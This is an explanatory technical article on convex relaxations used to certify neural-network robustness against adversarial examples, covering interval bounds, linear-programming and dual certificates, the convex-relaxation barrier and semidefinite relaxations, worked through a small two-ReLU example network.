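# Convex relaxations in AI safety: what they guarantee and what they leave out

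## What a convex relaxation is and what a certificate says

Convex relaxation is a technique from mathematical optimization that replaces a problem too hard to solve exactly with a convex one that is far easier to solve. The optimum of the convex problem bounds the optimum of the original. In AI safety, its main use is to prove that a neural network behaves as intended on every input in some set, including untested ones. Researchers also use convex problems to train robust or constrained models and to extract readable features from a model's activations, but these problems often don't provide such a bound.

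### Adversarial examples and the margin

The demand for such proofs goes back to a weakness in image classifiers. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a hardly perceptible change to an image can make a network misclassify it, and that the same change can fool a second network trained on different data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe these adversarial examples as small perturbations deliberately chosen to be the worst possible. Random noise rarely produces one, but an attacker can find one with little computation. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports that attacks using only the image encoder still succeed against newer models that handle images and text together.

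Testing a network against known attacks doesn't show whether a better attack would succeed. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) recounts how one defence after another looked effective until someone tuned the attack. A certificate is meant to end that cycle. It is a computed proof that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set.

For a classifier, the property usually concerns margins. The network computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class. The perturbation set is the set of inputs that the certificate covers, often all inputs within distance ε of a given one. Robustness then becomes a minimization problem, which Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, write essentially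 as follows:

minimize f_correct(x′) − f_rival(x′) over all x′ in the perturbation set and all rival classes.

If the minimum is positive, no input in the set changes the prediction. If it is negative, the input that attains it is an adversarial example.

*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) shows that any "and/or" combination of linear inequalities on a network's outputs can be put in this format by adding a few layers to the end of the network. The same methods can therefore check, for example, that an aircraft collision-avoidance network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, one of the properties proved in *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017).

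### Why the exact minimum is out of reach in general

According to *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026), verifying a network with no nonlinear activation functions would reduce to a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. Nonlinear activation functions make the problem harder. A ReLU, the function max(0, x), either passes its input through or outputs zero. If we fix which of the two each ReLU does, the problem is linear again, but n ReLUs give up to 2ⁿ combinations.

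Katz and colleagues proved that no clever method avoids this explosion in every case, unless P = NP. Their proof translates a famous hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all of them at once. Let each variable be a network input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A clause with the literals q1, q2 and q3 becomes

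1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3)),

which equals 1 if at least one literal is true and 0 if none is. A negated variable enters as 1 − x. A last neuron adds up the clause outputs. With n clauses, asking whether this sum can reach n is the same as asking whether the formula has a solution. A fast exact verifier would thus be a fast solver for 3-SAT, and through it for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which is the class that computer scientists call NP.

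Exact verification remains hard when inputs can be fractional, as they can in real perturbation sets. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) builds a network with four ReLUs per clause whose maximum over the continuous box is (m − u)/3, where m is the number of clauses and u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false. Rounding a fractional input to zeros and ones never lowers the output, so the maximum is always reached at an input of zeros and ones.

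One bad input is enough to show that a network is not robust, but a proof of robustness has to cover infinitely many inputs. Deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete, and deciding whether there are none is coNP-complete, so neither problem has a polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP.

Nor do the obvious simplifications help:

- Small networks: Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, prove hardness for two layers and a single output, whatever the shape of the input region, so long as it contains an open set. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves it for networks only four neurons wide.
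- Approximate answers: Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, show that even approximating a ReLU network's maximum within any fixed factor is NP-hard.
- Noise: one might hope that the hard cases depend on perfectly aligned weights and dissolve under a little random noise. Soltanalian shows that they survive it, under a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP.

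These hardness results concern the worst case. Soltanalian says explicitly that the theorem does not make typical trained networks hard to verify, and Katz and colleagues proved properties of real prototype networks with 300 ReLUs each. But Salman and colleagues report that the program Katz and colleagues used could take several hours to find the smallest harmful perturbation for one input to a network of that size. The hardness results don't rule out exact verification of a particular network, but they explain why researchers looked for faster methods.

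### Relaxing the problem

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never runs below the graph. Minimizing a convex function over a convex set is comparatively easy because any point where the function is lowest in its neighbourhood is also where it is lowest in the whole set.

ReLU is a convex function, but the requirement that a neuron's output y equal max(0, z) for its input z is not a convex constraint. The (z, y) pairs (−1, 0) and (1, 1) both satisfy it, but their midpoint (0, 0.5) does not. The set of values that a network can produce is therefore not convex, and a search over it can get stuck at a local optimum.

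A convex relaxation replaces that bent set with a convex set that contains it, called an outer approximation. In place of the equation, one might allow every pair (z, y) in some region around the ReLU's graph. Every state the real network can reach remains available, along with some that it cannot reach. Since the minimization now runs over a larger set, its result can only be equal or lower:

relaxed minimum ≤ true minimum.

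If the relaxed minimum is positive, so is the true one, and the network is robust. A negative relaxed minimum is inconclusive, because the point that attains it may be a combination of neuron values that no input produces, and the true minimum may lie on either side of zero. How often this happens depends on the relaxation gap, which is the difference between the bound and the true optimum. Running an attack as well helps to locate the true minimum, because the margin at any concrete input is an upper bound on it.

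A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it certifies every true property, given enough time. A verifier that relies only on a relaxation is sound but usually incomplete, so it needs a third possible answer, "unknown". A search for adversarial examples that declares the network robust whenever it finds none is complete but not sound, as Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World*.

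Papers do not agree on these words, and some use them the other way round. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) treats the requirement that every reported violation be real as part of completeness, while *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) treats it as part of soundness. "False positive" means a certificate for something false in *FAME* (2026), but a false alarm in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022). It also helps to check how a paper counts unknown results. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026), for example, applies the label verified "non-robust" to robust inputs that loose bounds fail to certify.

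### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and two ReLUs. Its margin is

margin = 2.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2).

Here the exact minimum is easy to find. The margin is a constant minus two convex functions, and such a function always reaches its minimum over a square at one of the corners. At (1, 1) and (1, −1) the margin is 0.5, and at (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) it is 2.5. The true minimum is 0.5 and the network is robust. (The shortcut does not carry over to real networks, which add some ReLUs and subtract others, and a box with d inputs has 2ᵈ corners anyway.)

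Interval bounds are the relaxation that needs the least computation. The method computes a lower and an upper limit for each neuron separately, one layer at a time. In this example, x1 + x2 lies between −2 and 2, so the ReLU that receives it outputs a value between 0 and 2. The same holds for x1 − x2. Subtracting the largest possible value of each ReLU gives a lower bound of 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5. The relaxation gap is 2, and because the bound is negative, the method cannot certify the network even though it is robust.

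The relaxation is loose because interval bounds discard the fact that both ReLUs depend on the same x2. The ReLU of x1 + x2 reaches 2 only when x2 = 1, and the ReLU of x1 − x2 reaches 2 only when x2 = −1, so no input makes both equal 2. In the real network, the two ReLU outputs never add up to more than 2, which confines them to a triangle, while the relaxation allows the entire square from 0 to 2 in each direction. The relaxation's minimum is at the corner (2, 2), which no input produces. Other relaxations keep track of more of this dependence. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, note that among the methods they study, interval bounds are the only ones that lose precision even on the linear layers.

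Shrinking or widening the range of the inputs shows every case that can arise:

| Range of x1 and x2 | True minimum | Interval bound | Robust? | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | yes | yes |
| −1 to 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 | yes | no |
| −1.5 to 1.5 | −0.5 | −3.5 | no | no |

Using only the interval bounds, you could not meaningfully distinguish the last two rows, because both bounds are negative and a negative bound of any size does not prove danger.

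### A bound or a substitute

In the toy network, the convex relaxation gives a bound on the answer to the real problem. People also use convex problems as substitutes, solving one that resembles the real problem without any guarantee about how the two answers relate. A common example is a surrogate loss, which replaces the error rate during training because it is easier to minimize. A loose bound can only fail to certify a property that holds, whereas a poor substitute can give a wrong answer without any warning.

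The toy network shows the difference. Suppose someone replaces each ReLU(z) with the straight line z/2, which has the right average slope. The margin becomes 2.5 − x1, which is convex and easy to minimize. With inputs between −1.5 and 1.5, its minimum is 1, so the network looks robust. But the true margin at the input (1.5, 0) is −0.5. The straight line lies below the ReLU for every nonzero z, so the simplified problem no longer contains the real one, and nothing in the substitute calculation reveals the mistake.

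### What a certificate is conditional on

A valid certificate covers only the inputs in its perturbation set. Certifying the toy network for inputs up to 0.5 doesn't establish how it behaves at 1.5, and certifying an image classifier against small changes to pixel values usually doesn't cover a rotated photograph.

A certificate also covers only the property that someone wrote down. In use, when nobody knows the correct label, a verifier can certify only that the prediction stays the same. Brau and colleagues stress that a model that is confidently wrong about an input may well receive a certificate, which then guarantees that the model stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust at a given ε. Because verifiers miss some robust inputs, this figure is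 a lower bound on the network's accuracy under worst-case attacks of that size.

In the proof, the network is a mathematical function computed in exact real arithmetic. Szász and colleagues argue that the program people run is a different object, because its rounding errors depend on the hardware and the order of operations.

Finally, the verifier's code has to be correct, since an algorithm can be sound on paper and still be implemented with bugs. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) documents a certifier that adds an extra score to the network's output, which should exceed all the others whenever the prediction is not robust. For a toy network that gives two classes exactly equal scores at the input 0, the code certified that input as robust for every ε, although it lies on the boundary between the classes. Such errors are hard to catch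 without inspecting the code. *SoundnessBench* (2024) points out that benchmarks commonly check verifiers against one another, which fails when one tool reports a proof and no other tool can find a counterexample. It provides test problems with planted counterexamples, so any verifier that certifies one of them has a bug.

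## The linear-programming certificate and how loose it is

Interval bounds could not certify the toy network because they track only each neuron's range. A tighter method also tracks approximately how each neuron's output depends on its input. It combines these relations in a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints that standard software solves efficiently. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) shows how to compute a certificate based on this idea without running a linear-programming solver.

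### The triangle around one ReLU

Suppose we know that the input z of a ReLU stays between a lower limit l and an upper limit u over the whole perturbation set. If l is at least 0, the output y always equals z. If u is at most 0, y is always 0. Both cases are linear, so only the unstable neurons, where l < 0 < u, need relaxing.

The graph of an unstable ReLU runs flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (u, u). The smallest convex set that contains this bent line is the triangle with those three points as corners, and each side of the triangle gives one inequality:

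- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The last one is the straight line through (l, 0) and (u, u), which has slope u/(u − l). In *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (2021), De Palma, Behl and colleagues call the resulting triangle the Planet relaxation, credit it to Ehlers (2017), and describe it as the usual choice in the field. The triangle is loosest at z = 0, where the real output is 0 but it allows anything up to −ul/(u − l). With limits of −2 and 2, the error there is 1.

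Relaxing the exact formulation of the problem gives the same triangle. Let t be 1 if the ReLU passes its input through and 0 if it outputs zero. The constraints y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ut and y ≤ z − l(1 − t) describe the ReLU exactly. This is a mixed-integer linear program, and the choice between 0 and 1 at every unstable neuron brings back the exponential number of combinations. If t can take any value from 0 to 1, so that a neuron can in effect be partly on, the program becomes linear. The largest y that any t permits is then u(z − l)/(u − l), which is the upper edge of the triangle.

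### One linear program for the whole network

The full program has one variable for each input and two for each neuron, z and y. Its constraints are the limits on the inputs, the equations of the linear layers, and the three inequalities for each unstable neuron. We minimize the margin under these constraints, once for each rival class.

We need the limits l and u to construct each triangle. For the first layer, they follow directly from the input ranges. For a deeper neuron, we can minimize and then maximize its input subject to the triangles of the earlier layers, which takes two linear programs per neuron. Interval bounds also provide limits, with less computation. Any limits that enclose the neuron's true range keep the certificate valid, but wider limits make bigger triangles, so looseness in an early layer carries over into all the later ones.

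In the toy network, the margin is 2.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), with x1 and x2 between −1 and 1. Both ReLUs have limits −2 and 2, so the upper side of each triangle is y ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding the two gives

y1 + y2 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The margin bound is therefore 2.5 − 3 = −0.5. The relaxation reaches this bound, for example, at the input (1, 0), where both ReLUs output 1 but the triangles allow each to output 1.5. The true minimum is 0.5, so the network is robust, but the bound still doesn't certify it, although the relaxation gap has shrunk from 2 to 1.

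If the inputs range from −r to r instead, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Lower bound on the margin | Certifies the network for r below |
|---|---|---|
| Exact minimum | 2.5 − 2r | 1.25 |
| Linear program | 2.5 − 3r | 0.83 |
| Interval bounds | 2.5 − 4r | 0.625 |

### Any dual solution is already a proof

The calculation for the toy network was a short proof. We added up some of the linear program's inequalities to get a bound, which holds even if another combination would give a tighter one.

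The dual of a linear program searches for the best proof of this kind. It assigns a non-negative multiplier to each inequality, and a multiplier of either sign to each equation, so that the variables cancel and leave a lower bound on the margin. Every permitted choice of multipliers gives a valid bound, and the best choice gives exactly the minimum of the linear program. The interval calculation is a permitted but worse choice. It applies z ≤ 2 to each neuron separately, which gives y ≤ 2 for both and a lower bound of −1.5 on the margin.

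A primal solver moves through points whose margin is at or above the relaxed minimum, so if it stops early, it may report a number too high to be a valid bound. A dual solver approaches the minimum from below, so it can stop at any time and still give a valid bound. De Palma and colleagues list this as a reason to prefer dual methods.

Wong and Kolter skip the search and set the multipliers by a fixed rule. It amounts to working backwards through the network:

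1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the outputs of the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each unstable neuron's output by a line. If its weight is negative, a large output lowers the margin, so use the upper side of the triangle. If its weight is positive, a small output lowers the margin, so use a line αz with α between 0 and 1. Such a line never lies above the ReLU.
3. Write each z as a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer before, and repeat until only the network's inputs are left.

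The result is a linear function that lies below the margin everywhere in the perturbation set: margin(x′) ≥ a·x′ + b. If each input may move by at most ε from its value in x, the minimum of this function is

a·x + b − ε(|a1| + … + |ad|).

For the toy network, the linear function is 0.5 − x1, with a minimum of −0.5. The rule finds the optimum of the linear program here, but in general it may not. The arithmetic closely resembles backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients in training. Wong and Kolter also trained networks to have better certificates.

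Wong and Kolter (2018) tested the certificate on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.1 on pixel values from 0 to 1. They compared it with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly moves an image in the direction that most increases the network's loss and returns it to the perturbation set whenever it leaves. For a network trained against the certificate, the attack caused errors on 4.11% of test images, and the certificate proved that no attack within ε could exceed 5.82%. The network's true worst-case error on the test set is therefore known to within two percentage points. For a network trained in the ordinary way, the attack reached 81.68% and the certificate's upper bound was 100%, so it certified no images. The attack showed that most of those images were vulnerable, but neither method determines whether the other 18.32% were.

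### One line on each side

The backward procedure uses a single line below each ReLU, while the triangle has two lower sides. Several verifiers make the same simplification and differ mainly in how they choose the slope of the lower line. Fast-Lin and DeepZ make the lower line parallel to the upper one. CROWN and DeepPoly choose a slope for each neuron so that the two lines enclose as little area as possible. This area is linear in the slope, which ranges from 0 to 1, so it is smallest at slope 1 if u is larger than −l and at slope 0 if u is smaller.

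According to Salman and colleagues, CROWN gives the same numerical bounds as DeepPoly, which came from a different line of research, and Fast-Lin gives the same bounds as DeepZ. None of the four methods needs a linear-programming solver, and their running time grows with the square of the number of layers. Interval bounds are the extreme case, where each substitution goes back only one layer.

In *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026) note that under mild conditions this backward substitution gives the same answer as solving the linear program with two lines per neuron, and that the lines with the smallest area need not give the best final bound. For example, the true minimum of ReLU(x) − x/2 for x between −1 and 2 is 0. The smallest-area rule bounds ReLU(x) below by the line x, which leaves x − x/2 = x/2 and gives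 a bound of −0.5. Using the line x/2 instead gives a bound of exactly 0.

Every slope between 0 and 1 is valid, so the verifier α-CROWN can adjust the slopes by gradient descent without risking a false certificate. Kern and colleagues extend this approach to other activation functions, including GELU, which GPT models use. For any activation function f and any slope m, they set the upper line's intercept to the maximum of f(x) − mx between l and u, which guarantees that the line is valid. In their experiments, their method verified up to 7.8 times as many properties as earlier methods.

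### A limit that all these methods share

By 2019 there were many such verifiers, some working on the relaxed problem directly and others on a dual. Salman and colleagues put them all into one framework and showed that better algorithms of this type can narrow the gap only as far as the program that gives each neuron its smallest convex set, which for a ReLU is the triangle.

Salman and colleagues proved that a verifier gets the same bound whether it relaxes the ReLUs and then takes the dual or takes the dual of the original nonconvex problem, so the second route does not avoid this ceiling. The dual replaces each equation y = max(0, z) with a penalty for violating it, weighted by a multiplier. Once the multipliers are fixed, the minimization splits into a separate small problem for each neuron, which is to minimize a linear function of z and y over the graph of the ReLU. A linear function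 has the same minimum over a set as over the smallest convex set containing it, which for the ReLU graph is the triangle. Each small problem therefore has the same minimum as it would under the triangle relaxation.

The theorem covers only methods that relax one activation at a time and use only the range of its input. De Palma and colleagues work with a tighter linear program, due to Anderson and others, that relaxes each ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it. For the toy network's first ReLU, it includes the constraint y1 ≤ x2 + 1, which holds because x1 is at most 1. For the second, it includes y2 ≤ 1 − x2. Adding the two gives y1 + y2 ≤ 2, so the margin bound becomes 0.5 and the gap disappears. The number of constraints can grow exponentially with the number of inputs to a neuron, but an algorithm can quickly find the most violated one and add constraints only as needed. Relaxing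 several neurons jointly is another way to get past the theorem's limit.

### How much the ceiling mattered in practice

The ceiling matters little if it is close to the true value. To measure the gap, Salman and colleagues solved the triangle program exactly, including the two programs per neuron that give the tightest limits. This took about 100 million small jobs on a cluster of 1,000 machines and used more than 22 CPU-years in total. The networks were small by today's standards, and the images came from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs.

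In one experiment they estimated the robust error, which is the share of test images that a network misclassifies either as they are or after some change within ε. An attack gives a lower limit on this figure and a certificate gives an upper limit. They also ran an exact mixed-integer solver with a limit of one hour, which sometimes left a range instead of a single value. These are some of their results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each:

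| Training | ε | PGD attack | True robust error | Exact linear program | Wong and Kolter's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| On attacked images | 0.03 | 4.17% | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Against the certificate | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| Against the certificate | 0.2 | 33.85% | 36.33% | 37.50% | 41.67% |

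Solving the linear program exactly always brought the bound closer to the true value, but only modestly for the first three networks. With ordinary training and ε = 0.02, at least 12.9% of the test images were robust and correctly classified, but even the best possible bound of this type could not certify them. For networks trained against the certificate, at ε = 0.2, the linear program overestimates the error by about 1.2 percentage points and the attack underestimates it by about 2.5, so more of the remaining uncertainty comes from the attack than from the relaxation.

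The paper's best-known figure comes from its other experiment. For ten images from each dataset, Salman and colleagues compared the largest ε they could certify with the smallest ε at which PGD succeeded. On MNIST, the attack distance was 1.5 to 5 times the certified distance for networks with ordinary training or training on attacked images, and less than 1.5 times for networks trained against the certificate. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was between 1.5 and 2. In a small convolutional network with ordinary training, Wong and Kolter's rule certified an average distance of 0.015, the exact linear program certified 0.019, and PGD succeeded at 0.053.

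It is tempting to read the factor of 1.5 to 5 as the looseness of the relaxation, but it combines two errors. The true distance to the nearest adversarial example lies somewhere between the certified distance and the attack distance, so

attack distance / certified distance = (attack distance / true distance) × (true distance / certified distance).

The first factor on the right depends on how weak the attack is, and the second on how loose the relaxation is. In the toy network, the true distance is 1.25 and the linear program certifies up to 0.83, so the relaxation accounts for a factor of 1.5. Suppose a poor attack changes only x2 and leaves x1 at 0. The margin along that line is 2.5 − |x2|, so the attack doesn't succeed until |x2| reaches 2.5. The measured ratio is then 3, with a factor of 2 from the weak attack and 1.5 from the relaxation. PGD is a much stronger attack, but it isn't guaranteed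 to find the nearest adversarial example. The results in the table suggest that for networks without certificate training the relaxation was the larger problem, at least where the exact solver came close to finishing. But they come from a different experiment, so they don't show how much of the factor of 5 comes from the attack and how much from the relaxation.

### Growth with depth and input radius

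Salman and colleagues expected looseness to build up in deep networks, because each layer's limits depend on those of earlier layers. In *The Cost of Relaxation*, Papamichail, Varsos and colleagues (2026) study this growth directly. They copy a network and replace every ReLU in the copy with the upper side of its triangle, using limits from interval bounds. The copy's activations are all linear, so the whole copy is a single linear function. They give the network and the copy the same input and measure the largest difference between corresponding outputs.

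Their lower bound on the worst such difference contains a product over the layers, where each layer contributes its weights multiplied by the slopes u/(u − l). They conclude that the difference grows exponentially with depth when all of these products of weight and slope are at least 1 in size. They also found exponential growth in 30 random networks of increasing depth. Those networks don't meet the condition, since their weights are between −1 and 1, but the difference probably grows anyway because each neuron adds up many inputs. The measured averages are weaker evidence because the paper describes drawing 100,000 test inputs from the whole range of −1 to 1, while the relaxation covered only a radius of 0.025. Outside that radius, the upper lines need not lie above the ReLUs. The bounds they calculated analytically for the same networks don't depend on these samples.

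To test the effect of the input radius, Papamichail and colleagues used two small networks, with one and two hidden layers, trained on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. Here the test inputs did come from the region the relaxation covered, and the average difference grew roughly linearly with the radius.

Papamichail and colleagues measure the difference between two outputs at the same input, whereas the relaxation gap compares two minima, which may occur at different inputs. In the toy network with inputs from −1 to 1, the copy's margin is 0.5 − x1, which is 0.5 at the input (0, 0). The true margin there is 2.5, so the difference is 2. The relaxation gap is only 1, because neither minimum occurs at (0, 0). For inputs from −r to r, the largest difference is 2r and the gap is r, so both grow linearly but at different rates. Exponential growth of the difference is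 therefore a reason to expect poor certificates for deep networks, but it doesn't measure how poor they are.

The paper also reports the share of inputs that the copy and the network classify differently. This share rises steeply above some radius and approaches 100% once the radius reaches half the pixel range. A verifier uses the relaxation only as a bound, not as a substitute for the network, so this disagreement is not alarming.

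The paper's vocabulary can obscure this point. Papamichail and colleagues call convex relaxation "complete, but unsound", whereas Kern and colleagues, like most of the field, call it sound but incomplete. The reversed terms make some sense for checking whether a network can produce a particular output, because a relaxation can include outputs that the network cannot produce. They do not fit robustness certificates because, as Papamichail and colleagues note, the exact encoding would also certify every region that the relaxation certifies as robust.

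## The semidefinite certificate

The limit that Salman and colleagues proved applies to methods that relax each ReLU separately. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) presents a method that exceeds this limit by relaxing all the ReLUs together. The relaxation has variables for neuron values and for the products of those values, so its constraints can link two neurons that depend on the same input. It certifies the toy network for inputs between −1 and 1, which the linear program could not.

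### From products to a matrix

A ReLU with input z and output y satisfies three conditions:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y(y − z) = 0

The last condition means that y is either 0 or z, and the other two make y the larger of the two. Limits on an input can also be written as a quadratic constraint, because x lies between l and u exactly when x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu.

For the toy network, let v = (1, x1, x2, y1, y2) contain the constant 1, the two inputs and the two ReLU outputs, and let P be the 5 × 5 matrix of all products of two entries of v. Each condition is linear in the entries of P. For example, the first ReLU's input is x1 + x2, so its third condition is y1² = y1x1 + y1x2, a linear equation in three entries of P.

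The problem is still nonconvex, because P must be a table of products of a single list v, which means that it has rank one. The relaxation drops this requirement and requires only that P be positive semidefinite, meaning that wᵀPw is nonnegative for every list of numbers w. A true table of products always meets this condition, because wᵀPw is then the square of w·v, so the relaxation contains every state that the network can reach. Minimizing a linear function of such a matrix under linear constraints is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard solvers handle in polynomial time.

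Once we fix x1 and x2, the triangle relaxation lets the two outputs vary independently. The matrix in the semidefinite relaxation also has entries for x1x2 and y1y2. The semidefinite condition constrains all the entries at once, so a choice for one neuron narrows the choices for the other.

### The toy network in vectors

A matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when its entries are the dot products of some set of vectors, so we can picture the relaxation as replacing each number in the network with a vector. The constant 1 becomes a vector e of length 1, and a neuron's value becomes the component of its vector along e. If every vector is parallel to e, the vectors reduce to ordinary numbers that describe a real state of the network, but the relaxation also allows vectors that point in other directions.

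The condition y² = yz becomes y·y = y·z, or y·(y − z) = 0. The vectors y and y − z are thus at right angles, which puts y on the sphere whose diameter runs from 0 to z. The centre of this sphere is z/2 and its radius is half the length of z, so the component of y along e can be at most

y·e ≤ (z·e + |z|)/2.

If z is parallel to e, the right-hand side equals the ReLU of z's value. The relaxation is loose when z is longer than its component along e.

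For a single ReLU with limits −2 and 2, the length of z is at most 2, and the formula gives the upper side of the triangle, z/2 + 1. If the limits are not symmetric around 0, the formula gives a curve that bulges above the triangle. The linear program is therefore at least as tight for one ReLU, and the semidefinite program gains its advantage only when there is a second neuron.

In the toy network, z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2, and the input limits say that the vectors x1 and x2 have length at most 1. Adding the bounds for the two ReLUs gives

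(y1 + y2)·e ≤ x1·e + (|z1| + |z2|)/2.

The linear program in effect lets both z1 and z2 have length 2. But z1 and z2 are the diagonals of the parallelogram with sides x1 and x2, so

|z1|² + |z2|² = 2|x1|² + 2|x2|² ≤ 4.

If one has length 2, the other must have length 0. The sum of their lengths is largest when both are √2, which makes the last term of the bound √2. Since x1·e is at most 1, the two ReLUs sum to at most 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The margin is therefore at least 0.09, which proves that the network is robust. The relaxation reaches 1 + √2 when x1 = e and x2 is a unit vector at right angles to e, so the relaxation gap is 0.41, compared with 1 for the linear program. For inputs from −r to r, the semidefinite bound certifies the network up to r = 1.04, the linear program up to 0.83, and an exact method up to 1.25.

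Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate the difference with the same pair of ReLUs, then show that the advantage can grow with the size of the network. Their example network has one hidden layer with random weights of −1 or 1, takes inputs between −1 and 1, and outputs the sum of its ReLUs. With d inputs and d neurons, the linear program's upper bound on this sum is at least d²/2, while the semidefinite bound almost always grows only like d^1.5.

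### Three networks trained for other purposes

Raghunathan and colleagues tested their certificate on three MNIST networks that nobody had trained against it. Grad-NN has one hidden layer of 500 neurons, and its training penalized a different semidefinite bound, on the network's gradient. LP-NN has the same size, and Wong and Kolter had trained it against their linear-programming certificate. PGD-NN has hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons and learned from attacked images. The table gives the error under a PGD attack and the share of 1,000 test images that each method failed to certify at ε = 0.1:

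| Network | PGD attack | Semidefinite program | Linear program | Gradient bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-NN | 15% | 20% | 97% | 35% |
| LP-NN | 18% | 20% | 22% | 93% |
| PGD-NN | 9% | 18% | 100% | not applicable |

The linear program and the gradient bound each work well only on the network trained with that method. Raghunathan and colleagues attribute the linear program's failure on Grad-NN to unstable neurons. For a typical image, about 75% of Grad-NN's hidden neurons can switch on or off, compared with 20% of LP-NN's. The semidefinite program does well on all three networks, and it even gives Grad-NN and LP-NN better certificates than the methods used to train them.

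The 100% figure for PGD-NN makes linear programming look weaker than it is, because both programs used interval bounds for the deeper layers. Salman and colleagues' tighter bounds would probably have helped. The comparison is fair for the two networks with a single hidden layer, because interval arithmetic gives exact bounds for them.

The attack and the certificate together leave 9% of the images undecided on PGD-NN. Some of these may be vulnerable to a somewhat stronger attack, since the images without a certificate had an average margin of 1.2 after the attack, compared with 4.5 for the certified ones.

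The semidefinite certificate takes a lot of computation. The matrix for Grad-NN has a row and a column for the constant, each of the 784 pixels and each of the 500 neurons, which makes about 1.65 million entries. On a four-core processor, a semidefinite computation took about 25 minutes on average, and a linear program took about 5 minutes. In *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (Maleki, Sadig and colleagues, 2026), the semidefinite certificate took 329 minutes per image on Grad-NN, or about 37 minutes for each of the nine rival classes.

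The semidefinite solver sometimes fails to converge. In an example from *Cascading Robustness Verification*, a linear program certified 14% of the images and a semidefinite program certified 22%. Running the semidefinite program only on the images the linear program hadn't certified brought the total to 36%. Since 36 is the sum of 14 and 22, the two methods certified entirely different images, even though the semidefinite relaxation should be tighter. The paper attributes this to inputs on which the semidefinite solver didn't converge. Starting with the linear program also cut the time from 156 minutes to 72.

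### When the relaxation is exact

If the optimal matrix has rank one, it describes a real state of the network and the bound is exact. *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, 2020) works out when this happens for a modified attack problem. The attacker picks target values for the last hidden layer and looks for the smallest change to the input that brings the layer within distance ρ of the target. The usual problem of making another class outscore the correct one is the limit as ρ goes to infinity.

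Zhang gives a necessary and sufficient condition for the relaxation to be exact for a single ReLU. If the target output is 1 and the current input is −1, the relaxation is exact unless 0.5 ≤ ρ < 1. At ρ = 0.75, for instance, the output has to reach 0.25, so the input must rise by 1.25, but the relaxation's lower bound on that rise is only about 1.15. The error is on the safe side because it makes the network look slightly easier to attack than it is.

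For a whole hidden layer, Zhang proves that the relaxation is exact under either of two sets of conditions. In the trivial case, the layer is already within ρ of the target, so no change is necessary. The other case requires ρ to be small enough compared with the smallest target value, and the layer's current inputs to be close enough to the target. Both thresholds depend on the weights.

The theorem covers the problem with a target, and Zhang reports that the relaxation of the ordinary margin problem is generally loose. People sometimes leave out this restriction and say that the semidefinite certificate is exact for one hidden layer, but the toy network has one hidden layer and a gap of 0.41.

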